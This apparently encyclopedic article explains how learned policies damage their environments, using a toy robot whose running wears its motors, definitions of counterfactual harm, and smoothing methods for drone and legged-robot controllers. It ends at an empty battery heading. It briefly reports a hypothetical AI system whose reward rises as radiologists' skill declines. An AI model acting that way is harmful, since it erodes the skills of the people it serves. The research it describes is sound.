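# Negative side effects of learned policies on the environments they act in

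## Policies, rewards and the assumption of an unchanging environment

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what a system observes. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by hand. Learned policies control robots, recommend videos, time health messages on people's phones and edit software. Such a policy can do its task well and still leave the thing it acts on in worse condition. For example, motors wear out, a codebase becomes harder to change, or users lose patience and leave. Later policies then start from that worse condition and get less reward, even when they are better. AI safety researchers call such harm a negative side effect, meaning an undesirable effect of a policy's actions that its objective or model leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed avoiding such effects among five research problems concerning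 accidents in machine learning.

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Its standard methods assume that the environment stays the same from one trial to the next, which is false when the environment wears down.

### A robot with one job a day

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a toy robot that can walk or run to complete one task each day. Walking earns a reward of 8, and running, which finishes the task sooner, earns 10. Running also wears the motors, so the robot is slower the next day and earns less whichever way it moves. The paper doesn't specify the size of this loss. If it is 1 percent for each day of running, then after one such day the robot can earn 9.90 by running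 again or 7.92 by walking.

The environment is everything the policy acts on. By convention, this includes even a robot's own motors, because the policy cannot change them at will. The files that a coding agent edits and the people whom a recommender serves are part of the environment for the same reason. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including where the robot stands, how much charge its battery holds and how worn its motors are. At each step, the policy selects an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy receives a reward, a single number that the designer has chosen to express success.

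An episode is a run of such steps with a beginning and an end, here one day of work. The return is the total reward collected in the episode:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the number of steps. The toy robot makes one decision a day, so its return is simply 8 or 10 while it is new. Chance usually affects the return (a floor may be wet, a user may be busy), so researchers compare policies by their performance, the return a policy is expected to get in the environment as it is in a given episode:

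Jᵢ(π) = E[Gᵢ | Mᵢ, π]

Here π is the policy, Mᵢ is the environment in episode i, and E is the average over chance. The subscript matters because the same policy can perform differently when the environment changes. For example, "always run" has a performance of 10 on the first day and 9.90 on the second because the motors are different.

### How training raises the return

Training consists of many episodes and a small correction after each one. In one of the simplest methods, the policy holds a preference number H for each action, and a higher preference gives the action a higher probability. After an episode the training algorithm compares the return with the average of past returns, Ḡ, and adjusts the preference for the action just taken:

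H(action) ← H(action) + η · (G − Ḡ) · (1 − probability of that action)

The step size η is a small constant. With only two actions, the other preference moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a new robot walks and runs equally often, so that Ḡ is 9, and η is 0.1. A day of running gives a return of 10, which is 1 above average, and the correction raises the probability of running from 50 to about 52.5 percent. A day of walking would give a return of 8, which is 1 below average, and the correction would raise the probability of running by the same amount. After enough episodes, the robot runs almost every day. Large systems use a neural network instead of the two preferences and have more elaborate update rules, but the correction still depends on the return.

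If the reward measures only how fast the robot finishes, the condition of the motors has no influence on the policy. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for this, but a building may contain far too many breakable things to list. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the rest no weight, so optimisation can cause major disruption for a tiny gain in the task.

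*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this intuition. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a minimum value. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

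One example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100, so an even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If each quantity has a minimum of zero, optimizing only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each, reduces the other two to zero and lowers the total to about 14.1.

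The result depends on its assumptions. An attribute that competes with nothing in the objective may be unaffected. Running does not fade the robot's paint, for example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that driving omitted attributes to their floors is not necessarily harmful. For the loss to become arbitrarily large, the floor of a neglected attribute must be low enough, and the feasible states that keep the person's utility above any given level must form a bounded set, so that endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for endless losses in another. Speed and motor life do compete, however, as is usual when a machine earns more reward by working harder.

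The objective can also miss wear for a second reason, which a well-chosen reward does not fix. Wear from running today lowers the toy robot's reward from tomorrow onward, but the correction after today's episode uses only today's return. Training on the worn robot does not help much either, because wear shrinks the returns from running and walking, and their average, in the same proportion. On any given day, running still earns a quarter more than walking. Chandak and colleagues make this point about methods that track the best policy through changing conditions and assume that the changes come from outside. Such methods select running every day, which worsens the damage. At a loss of 1 percent per running day, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from the 24th day onward. By the 48th day its cumulative reward is lower than that of a robot that always walks, and after 100 days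 the totals are about 634 and 800.

Language-model agents have had the same short horizon. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, wrote that language-based AI had largely aimed for outcomes within the current episode, with little or no information carried over to the next. They expect future agents to live in long streams of experience and pursue goals over months or years. The objective would then cover slow damage, if the reward measures it.

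### A fresh start for every episode

Standard methods assume stationarity. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is that the rules that determine the next state and the reward do not change over time. Episodic training also assumes that each episode starts afresh, either from the same state or from one drawn from the same set. Under these two conditions, Mᵢ is the same for every i, a policy's performance has a single value that does not change, and a thousand episodes provide a thousand independent measurements of it.

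In a simulator, the programmer makes the assumption true. A reset command restores the starting conditions, and a simulated motor does not wear out unless somebody has coded it to. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical training runs go through thousands or millions of trials, each requiring a reset. Resets typically come every 100 to 1,000 steps, after a few seconds or minutes of operation. According to *Where to Intervene* (2025), changes in the dynamics or the reward are rare in simulated environments such as MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but plausible in real ones.

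Coding agents train in much the same way. For each task, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) built a Docker image, a packaged software environment that reproduces a repository at one saved version. It gave an agent up to four attempts per task and sorted the attempts by whether the repository's tests passed at the end. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which the training system provisions a software environment for every attempt, prepares it, opens it to the agent and then resets it. An agent in this cycle can pass the tests with a tangle of duplicated code and not have to deal with that code later, because its next attempt begins from a clean copy.

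Resets are useful because they make trials comparable and mistakes easy to undo, and many of the field's successes depend on them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the successes of deep reinforcement learning partly to two conditions: extensive interaction with the target environment or a faithful simulator, and an environment whose main features hardly change. Its example is the system that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. The developers trained the system entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller. Opponents vary from race to race, but the cars, controls and physics stay the same, and no car starts in worse condition because of earlier driving.

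### One machine, one history

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that real systems have no separate environments for training and evaluation, that often only one instance of the system exists, and that almost all physical systems can destroy or degrade themselves and their surroundings. Sharma and colleagues formalize the difference between episodic and autonomous learning. In the episodic setting an algorithm can draw a starting state any number of times, whereas in their autonomous setting it draws one only once, and everything afterwards follows from what the agent did before. Some of the results may be irreversible. For example, a robot arm can open and close a door indefinitely, but if it pushes an object out of its own reach, no sequence of actions will bring the object back. When they tested existing algorithms with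 few resets, even those designed for that purpose struggled, and the algorithms often got stuck in one part of the environment.

People can reset some environments by hand, with some effort or loss. A mechanic can replace a motor, and a team can restore an old version of a live codebase, though it loses the work that others have since built on top. Users are harder to reset. Gazi and colleagues describe phone-based health programmes in which a learned policy decides when to send a suggestion. Poorly delivered suggestions can lead a person to remove the app. The developers of one such programme, HeartSteps, have deployed it first among sedentary adults in the US Midwest, then twice among adults with hypertension in the Northwest, then among adults with obesity in the Southwest. None of these deployments reran an earlier one. Nobody can return the first participants to their starting state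 to find out how they would have responded to a different policy.

A further difficulty is partial observation, where the policy receives only some of the state or a noisy version of it. Wear is usually hidden from the policy, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that hidden changes of this kind, such as a pump's falling efficiency, often look in the data as though the environment's rules were changing.

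### The whole history as one episode

Strictly, the environment's rules never change, because motors wear according to fixed physical laws. If the state includes the wear and all the days are joined into one long episode, the environment is stationary. As Gazi and colleagues remark, one can always define the state as the entire history up to the present, and the next state then depends only on the current state and action. Treating the days as one episode also gives the right objective, because the total return over 100 days favours walking. A policy trained to maximise that total over many simulated lifetimes, with realistic wear in the simulator, could learn to walk.

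The long view provides little data. If a robot's 100 days of work count as one long episode instead of 100 short ones, they yield a single observation, which is a poor basis for estimating an average. Methods for learning from one unending stream get around this shortage by assuming ergodicity, roughly that the system can always return to any state it has visited, so that each condition recurs and the measurements accumulate. Chandak and colleagues reject this assumption for environments that change permanently. In their example of automated healthcare, the health of a population has one long history, and no one can revisit past years to try another treatment policy. The toy robot likewise passes only once through the amount of wear that 30 days of running produce, so it cannot observe what a different action that morning would have led to.

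A fleet of identical robots would ease the shortage of histories, since each robot contributes its own. A trustworthy model of wear would also help. Without either, learning from a single history requires cutting it into pieces again and making assumptions about how the condition left by one piece affects the next. How reasonable these assumptions are varies greatly between a motor, a codebase and a population of users.

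Any policy that acts in an environment where damage lasts therefore raises three questions. What does the policy do to its environment? How can the people responsible for it know, when the reward may remain high and the damage is hidden from them? How much of the damage can they predict before they run the policy?

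## Telling damage apart from poor performance and from outside change

A delivery robot's returns could fall by 20 percent from one month to the next for several reasons. If its policy is handling new routes badly, retraining will help. If the floors have iced over, returns will recover in spring. If the policy has worn out the motors, retraining on the worn robot may reinforce the habit that caused the wear. The returns are the same in each case, so definitions that distinguish these cases must refer to the environment and its history as well as to the reward.

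### Outside, policy-caused and hybrid change

Let Mᵢ again be the environment in episode i, and let Hᵢ be the record of what happened in that episode: the observations, actions and rewards. Chandak and colleagues describe change from one episode to the next by the probability

Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ = m′ | Mᵢ = m, Hᵢ = h)

that the environment will be m′ in the next episode, given that it is m in this one and that h happened in it. If h makes no difference to this probability, the environment undergoes only outside change. If h does make a difference, the change is policy-caused, and it is hybrid when outside influences also contribute. The literature's names for the three are passive, active and hybrid non-stationarity, a distinction that Chandak and colleagues took from a survey of the field, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

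Three simulated test problems illustrate outside change, policy-caused change, and a hybrid of the two. The change comes from outside in a diabetes simulator, where the patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption swing between two settings regardless of treatment. It is policy-caused in a hill-climbing problem, where a car loses engine force after each episode in proportion to its average speed. It is hybrid in a dispatching problem for air ambulances, where the rate of urgent calls rises and falls by itself, while each ambulance becomes slower the more often the dispatcher uses it.

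According to *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, the clear majority of experiments assume outside change, although the hybrid kind seems closest to many real applications. This assumption makes wear easy to misclassify. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists hardware ageing, along with seasons and market shifts, as a change outside the agent's control. That is right for corrosion, but a motor that ages faster when driven hard also belongs in the paper's separate category of change induced by actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) makes the same assumption in its simulations, where motor strength decays exponentially with the episode number from a chosen episode onward, regardless of how gently or violently the policy acts. Such experiments can show how well a controller copes with wear, but not how much wear it causes.

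Change caused by a policy need not be harmful. When the ride-hailing company Lyft matches a driver with a rider, the driver moves across the city, which changes the matches available next. Behdin and colleagues give this as a main example of action-induced change, and they report that Lyft's continually learning system improved pickup times and brought in over $30 million more a year. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) splits the shift in a system's data into an outside part and a policy-sensitive part and measures both in the same units, as distances between probability distributions. These distances measure how large a change is, but judging whether it is for the worse requires a comparison of value.

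### The robot, day by day

The toy robot's condition can be written as a single number w, which is 1 when the robot is new. Running earns 10w and multiplies w by 0.99. Walking earns 8w and leaves w as it was. A robot that always runs therefore earns

10 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

on day n, which is why its daily return drops below 8 on day 24.

It earns a total of 1000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) over n days, while a robot that always walks earns 8n. It is furthest ahead at the end of day 23, by 22.4, and has fallen behind by day 48.

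On day 24 the running robot and the walking robot could each do either thing, which gives four possible returns:

| Robot on day 24 | Return if it runs | Return if it walks |
|---|---|---|
| Has walked for 23 days | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| Has run for 23 days | 7.94 | 6.35 |

The motors have lost a fifth of their value to any policy, but the two robots earn 7.94 and 8 that day, a gap of 0.06 that someone comparing only their earnings might ignore. Running earns more on a given day, which hides almost all of the loss. Swapping the policies between the machines would expose it, because each column of the table compares the machines under the same policy.

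A method that attributes the decline to outside causes keeps choosing running because it underestimates the future return from walking. It estimates from the data that the returns from running and walking both fall by 1 percent a day, and it extends both trends to forecast 5.87 from running and 4.70 from walking on day 54. The forecast for running is correct, but the one for walking is too low because the decline would have stopped as soon as the robot stopped running. A robot that switched to walking on day 24 would still earn 6.35 on day 54. Chandak and colleagues point out that data collected mostly by running show how the value of walking changes while the robot runs, rather than while it walks, and their OPEN method corrects for this mismatch.

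A manager who understands the wear perfectly, but chooses between always running and always walking by the next month's total, will still choose running every month. Wear lowers all returns in proportion, so from any level of wear, walking takes 48 days to come out ahead, which is longer than the manager's planning horizon.

### Damage as a comparison

In philosophy, a standard account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a statistical measure. It compares an action with a default action or policy, which the person assessing the harm has to choose and which need not be doing nothing. The default may be a placebo for a drug, or standard clinical practice for a negligent doctor.

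The same idea yields a definition of damage to an environment. Let π be the policy that has been running and let the reference policy be one that could have run instead, under the same outside conditions. Let μ be any fixed policy used to test the two environments that result. Then

damage = J(μ, environment left by the reference policy) − J(μ, environment left by π)

where J is again performance. A positive number means that π left the environment worse for μ. Outside change affects both environments, so natural corrosion does not count against π unless the reference policy would have prevented it.

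The amount of damage depends on the reference. The robot that has run for 23 days now earns 6.35 a day by walking. A robot that had always walked would earn 8, so the damage against that reference is 1.65 a day. If the reference runs every other day, starting on the first, it has made 12 runs and would earn 7.09 by walking, so the damage is 0.74. If the reference always runs, the damage is zero. None of these answers is wrong. Richens and colleagues compare asking whether something was harmful to asking whether a treatment was effective, which also has no answer until somebody specifies the alternative.

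Doing nothing is not always a neutral reference point. In one published example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. Ordinarily she has only failed to benefit him, but if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, she has harmed him, because her duty as a clerk makes handing over the clubs the default. Similarly, if a robot lets its motors corrode when it could have oiled them, whether the corrosion counts as damage depends on whether oiling was part of its job.

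Other actors complicate the comparison. Suppose that Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. A plain comparison with what would have happened without Alice's act finds no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues resolve this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which isolates the direct effect of Alice's act. The same problem arises when several policies draw on a shared resource. If each would have used up what the others left, the plain comparison attributes no harm to any of them, although the resource is gone.

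A competing definition, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), counts an outcome as harm only if it is worse than the alternative and also falls below a default level of utility. Suppose the owner of the toy robot sets this level at a utility of 6 a day from walking. The robot stays above it for 28 runs and drops below it with the 29th, so the first 28 days of wear would not count as harm under this definition. This may suit an owner who wants to know when to call a mechanic, but it suits gradual wear badly, because the early runs did as much as the last one to bring the robot to that level. Richens and colleagues object more generally that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

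### Low returns without damage, and damage without low returns

A policy can perform poorly and leave its environment untouched. A robot that keeps taking wrong turns may earn a reward of 5 a day, but if its owner installs a better policy, it will earn 10 the same day. Learning can also make the environment seem to change when it hasn't. Some algorithms add a reward bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and the bonus shifts as data accumulate. Chandak and colleagues exclude such cases because the environment stays the same.

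Damage that lowers later returns eventually shows in the reward, but late and under every policy. On its tenth day the running robot earns 9.14, more than a walking robot ever does, although its motors have already lost almost 9 percent of their capacity. High returns therefore do not rule out damage, and even a long record of returns is not always enough to tell whether it has occurred. Zaichyk proves that in some settings the record of performance alone is not enough to identify effects of drift on the next step, even effects as large as the average drift per step.

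Some damage never affects the reward, sometimes because it affects only a different task. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies faults in motors that the current policy hardly uses. It calls a fault dormant if the policy would produce exactly the same distribution of observations with the fault as without it. The policy's data then contain no information about the fault, however much it collects, so finding the fault requires a deliberate test of the affected part. The faults in the paper arise at an unknown time and their cause is unspecified, but a policy could cause such faults. For example, if running shakes loose an arm joint that a robot does not need for deliveries, its delivery rewards will stay the same, and the damage will appear when somebody asks it to lift a box.

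A policy may also do damage to other people. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which radiologists come to rely on an AI system that marks up their scans. Senior doctors lose skill through disuse and catch fewer of the errors that the system also misses, while the system learns from the doctors' confirmations. A reward based on agreement could even rise as the doctors' independent judgement declines. This shows why the test policy μ in the definition of damage should sometimes differ from the policy in use. Here, the test should be how well the doctors read scans without help.

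### Effects missing from the model

"Negative side effect" and "damage" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) limits the first term to undesirable effects that the agent's model of the environment leaves out. Its standard example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model covers everything that affects the pushing time but omits the effect of a box on a rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug.

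In the formal model, each sequence of states and actions has a probability of causing a side effect in a given environment, and a penalty that depends on how much the user tolerates. The same dirt can therefore carry a much larger penalty in one home than in another.

This definition depends on what the agent's model contains. If an engineer adds motor wear to the toy robot's model, the wear stops being a negative side effect because it is now modelled, although running wears the motors exactly as before. The wear is still damage relative to a robot that walks. Conversely, a car that splashes a pedestrian, another of their examples, causes a negative side effect but may leave nothing behind that makes the next drive worse.

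Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set a slack, the amount of task reward that the agent may give up to avoid side effects. They estimate the slack needed by computing the best achievable reward in the agent's model, then disabling the harmful actions and computing it again. For the toy robot over 100 days, a model without wear predicts 1,000 from running and 800 from walking, so avoiding the wear appears to require giving up 200. In reality, running earns 634, which is 166 less than walking. The method assumes that the model includes everything that affects task reward, which is true for the rug but not for the motors. Their method of learning from feedback also covers only side effects visible immediately after an action, whereas a run reduces reward from the next day onward.

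### Wear that pays, repairs and welcome changes

Real motors wear a little even in ordinary walking, so if the reference is an idle robot, all useful work counts as damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect unavoidable if no policy can complete the task without some chance of causing it. An earlier taxonomy, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), notes that such effects force a trade-off with the task. For unavoidable wear, a more informative reference is the policy that completes the task with the least wear, so that only wear beyond that level counts as damage.

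A policy can damage its environment without being a mistake, because even excess wear is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose the owner will scrap the toy robot after day 100. The best schedule is to walk for 77 days and run for the last 23, which earns about 822 in total, compared with 800 for always walking. A day of running earns 2 more than a day of walking but reduces everything the robot would earn afterwards by 1 percent, so running is worthwhile once those future earnings are below 200, which happens on day 78. The final runs wear the motors as much as any other runs would, but nobody will need the motors again.

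If a mechanic fits new motors after 23 days of running, the robot is as good as one that has always walked, and the damage from then on is zero, but the motors still have to be paid for. The running robot's lead over the walking robot never exceeds 22.4, so running with regular repairs is better than walking only if new motors cost less than 22.4 in the units of the reward. If the maintenance department pays for the motors and the reward leaves out that cost, training will favour running however much they cost.

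The hardest cases are changes that some people welcome. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide harm, as an example from Richens and colleagues shows. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either treatment 80 percent survive. The second, however, kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it, and the first kills none. Their measure keeps such losses visible by averaging only the cases in which the default would have been better:

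harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

where U is the utility of the person affected. Benefit has its own average, so one person's gain does not cancel another's loss. A coding agent that rewrites a codebase in a new framework may likewise help the team that knows the framework and slow down the team that does not. With each team's way of working as the test policy μ, the definition of damage gives a negative number for one and a positive number for the other, and both are informative.

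A policy can also change the standard by which its effects are judged. A recommender that repeatedly suggests one kind of content may shift what its users like, and they may then approve of a change they would have rejected beforehand. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* leaves open whose utility to use. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the appropriate one. With a recommender, no one obviously has the parent's role, and the judgement can depend on whether users' earlier or later preferences are used.

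## How learned controllers wear out machines and batteries

Wear is easiest to study in machines, because engineers can directly measure a motor's current or a battery's capacity. A learned controller sends commands to motors, valves or chargers, often many times a second. Its reward usually measures only the result, such as how closely a drone follows its pilot's commands. Violent or rapidly changing commands heat motors and strain mechanical parts, and deep or fast charging reduces battery capacity.

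### Why learned controllers switch between extremes

Suppose a controller chooses a force a between −1, full force in one direction, and 1, full force in the other. In many machines the force enters the equations of motion linearly, so the long-run value of the action is k · a plus terms that do not depend on a, where k measures how much a little more force would help at that moment. If the reward does not penalise force, the best action is 1 whenever k is above zero and −1 whenever k is below zero, even if k is tiny. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If the reward subtracts a penalty of a², the controller maximises k · a − a² instead, and the best action is k/2, capped at −1 and 1. When k is 0.1, the best force is then 0.05 instead of 1.

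Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, applied this result from optimal control theory to learned controllers, which practitioners had often seen switching between extremes. They trained controllers with four standard algorithms on simulated tasks, once free to choose any force in the allowed range and once limited to the two extremes. In most tasks the limited controllers scored about as well as the free ones. The free controllers also learned to use mostly the extremes, especially in tasks with walking robots. In one task, where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, the reward included a penalty for force, and the controller used full force for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

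A controller that switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other oscillates when it overshoots its target. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on a toy task in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. The controller sees the gap between a number and its target and chooses how much to add, so the right action is to add exactly the gap. The trained controllers instead took something close to a fixed large step up or down, overshot and stepped back. Mysore and colleagues suspect that controllers which learn to oscillate early in training get stuck in that behavior. They also found that the problem seems worse when a controller can act much faster than the machine can respond.

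Oscillation heats a motor even when its effects on movement cancel out. According to *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), the main heat loss in the motors of electric legged robots grows with the square of the torque, or turning force. A motor that alternates between full torque in opposite directions therefore heats as much as one that holds full torque, even though its average torque is zero. Rapid switching also speeds up mechanical wear.

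A simulator usually hides both problems because it doesn't model heat or wear. The robot's movement may also look acceptable, because its body responds slowly and smooths out jumps in the commands. Seyde and colleagues suggest that this may be why their bang-bang controllers coped with simulated sensor faults as well as the other controllers did.

### The quadrotor experiments

Mysore and colleagues worked on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose controller has to match the rotation speeds a pilot requests. An earlier learned controller, Neuroflight, tracked those speeds decently in simulation, and its developers had tuned its reward heavily for smoothness. On the real drone, its commands still oscillated so fast that the motors could overheat, and most of the controllers trained this way were not fit to fly.

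Filtering the commands on their way to the motors seems an obvious remedy, but a network that has trained without a filter expects the machine to respond at once. On the toy task, some filters caused slight overshoot and one made the controller lose control completely. Mysore and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the objective:

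J(π) − λ_T · ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S · ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

Here π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s, and the double bars denote the distance between two actions. The temporal penalty, weighted by λ_T, discourages large differences between successive actions. The spatial penalty, weighted by λ_S, discourages large differences between the action in sₜ and the action in a state s̄ₜ that the algorithm draws at random from the neighbourhood of sₜ. The spatial penalty makes the controller less sensitive to sensor noise and to differences between the simulator and the real drone. Neither penalty requires information about the motors.

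To measure smoothness, the method splits the command signal into its frequencies:

Sm = (2 / (n · f_s)) · Σ Mᵢ · fᵢ

Mᵢ is the amplitude of the signal at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling rate. A lower score means smoother control. A wobble at 100 cycles a second adds ten times as much to the score as an equally large wobble at 10. Scores from different tasks are not necessarily comparable.

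The test flights compared learned controllers with a PID controller, a classical design that corrects errors by a fixed formula:

| Controller | Current (amps) | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (PID) | 8.07 | 5.01 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 5.19 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.59 | 7.82 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 4.59 | 14.85 | 0.37 |
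| CAPS (both penalties) | 4.86 | 9.28 | 0.16 |

In flight, CAPS drew almost 80 percent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was considerably larger. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. The classical controller tracked slightly better than Neuroflight on about a third of the current, so accurate tracking did not require Neuroflight's oscillation. In simulation, Neuroflight had the lowest error of the three, at 7.30 against 9.26 for CAPS and 11.41 for the classical controller, but current was not reported. A developer who chose the controller with the lowest simulated error would have picked the one that drew the most current in flight.

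The comparison is slightly uneven, since the Neuroflight figures come from its developers' best controller and the CAPS figures are averages over ten. A more important limit is that the published flight results cover current, tracking error and smoothness, but not component lifetime. Mysore and colleagues conclude that CAPS greatly reduced the heating and wear of the motors. Less heating is a safe inference from so large a drop in current, but estimating how much longer the motors last would require running them until they fail, or at least testing their condition before and after many flights.

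### Later smoothing methods

CAPS penalises every change of action, including changes that the task needs. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Grad-CAPS, which penalises zigzags instead. The temporal penalty in CAPS is the same whether a command rises by 15 and then by another 10, or rises by 15 and then falls by 10. Grad-CAPS uses the difference between the two changes, which is 5 in the first case and 25 in the second. It also scales this difference by the net movement, which in simplified form gives 5/25 = 0.2 for the steady rise and 25/5 = 5 for the zigzag. When the task was to follow a square wave, which requires sudden jumps, CAPS lowered the average reward from −14.3 to −18.6, while Grad-CAPS kept it at −14.3.

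*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) simplifies the method further by dropping the spatial penalty. Researchers had thought this penalty necessary because the temporal penalty compares only consecutive states. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal penalty also limits how much the actions differ between two states that can lead to the same next state, because it pulls both actions towards the action in that next state. With squared differences, the average difference between such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. The proof does not cover all neighbouring states, but in the experiments the controllers also became less sensitive to noise.

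The CATS training method gradually raises the penalty for jerky control, so that the controller first learns to do the task and then to do it smoothly. On a simulated four-legged robot, one standard algorithm scored 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with the gradual increase. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, CATS reduced the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 63.2 percent on average, and the mean return was never below that of the controller trained without a penalty.

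Ahn and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, which had to bring its tip within 10 centimetres of a target and keep it there for one second. The unsmoothed controller always succeeded in simulation but reached only 8.3 percent of 36 targets on the real arm, because it could not hold still. CAPS reached 50 percent and CATS 72.2 percent. In a second task, placing a cube, the unsmoothed controller succeeded in four of ten attempts, CAPS in six and CATS in five, which is too few attempts to separate them. Oscillation can therefore ruin a task on real hardware, which is a reason for smoothing besides wear. Ahn and colleagues give wear as a motivation, but they measured only return, smoothness and success, and did not inspect the arm's joints.

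Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, trained controllers for the fans in a simulated seven-zone office, where each fan has four settings. To discourage switching, they added to the reward a penalty proportional to the change in setting. For their own controller, the penalty reduced a measure of fluctuation by 69 percent, from 6.86 to 2.13, while energy use barely changed, from 138.0 to 137.6 kilowatt-hours. The nine other controllers they tested also switched less under the penalty, but all of them used more energy, by 3 to 9 percent. One likely reason is that the new controller receives a forecast of how the building will warm or cool if nothing changes, which helps it avoid corrections it would later have to reverse. Yang and colleagues say that less switching may extend the life of the equipment, but their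 simulation does not model wear.

### Heat that builds up too slowly for training

Smooth commands can still overheat a motor. A robot that walks in a crouch under a heavy load constantly needs high torque in its legs, and penalizing changes in action does not discourage that. Ségas and colleagues studied this on the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. Carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second, the robot walked for 19 minutes under an ordinary learned controller before shutting down.

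That controller's reward already included terms for the power used in the joints and for its distribution among them. These terms did not prevent the shutdown, which depends on the hottest motor rather than on total power. Adding motor temperatures to the reward would not help much either, because a training episode lasts only seconds and a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 watts of heat eventually raises a motor's temperature by about 20 degrees, but only by about half a degree in 20 seconds, so good and bad gaits produce almost the same motor temperatures within an episode.

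Ségas and colleagues solved this by pricing the temperature at which the motor would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. For a single isolated motor, heating and cooling balance at

T_settled = T_room + P / g

where P is the heat produced in watts and g is the heat that escapes for each degree of difference from the room. The real motors also warm one another and the robot's body, so the calculation has to solve 13 linked equations, which takes microseconds. The result responds to a change of gait within one stride. The reward then subtracts a penalty that depends mainly on the hottest predicted joints.

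With this penalty, the robot walked for 174 minutes with the same load, until its battery was empty. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature, even though the room was 4 °C warmer than in the earlier run. The robot stood more upright, which lowers the torque in its lower legs, and its power use fell from 244 to 142 watts. On a factory circuit with stairs and a ramp, the unloaded robot completed 47 laps instead of 25. But in simulation, the penalty increased errors in walking speed on stairs by 18 to 19 percent.

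Other researchers give the controller the measured temperatures. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) used them both as an input and in the reward. Their robot carried 3 kilograms for more than 27 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes with the ordinary controller.

These are the best measurements of physical strain in this line of work, but heat does not necessarily cause lasting damage. A motor that has shut down will work again once it cools. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) warns that sustained overheating may damage the hardware, but Ségas and colleagues did not check for such damage in their endurance tests.

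### Batteries and the depth of a cycle

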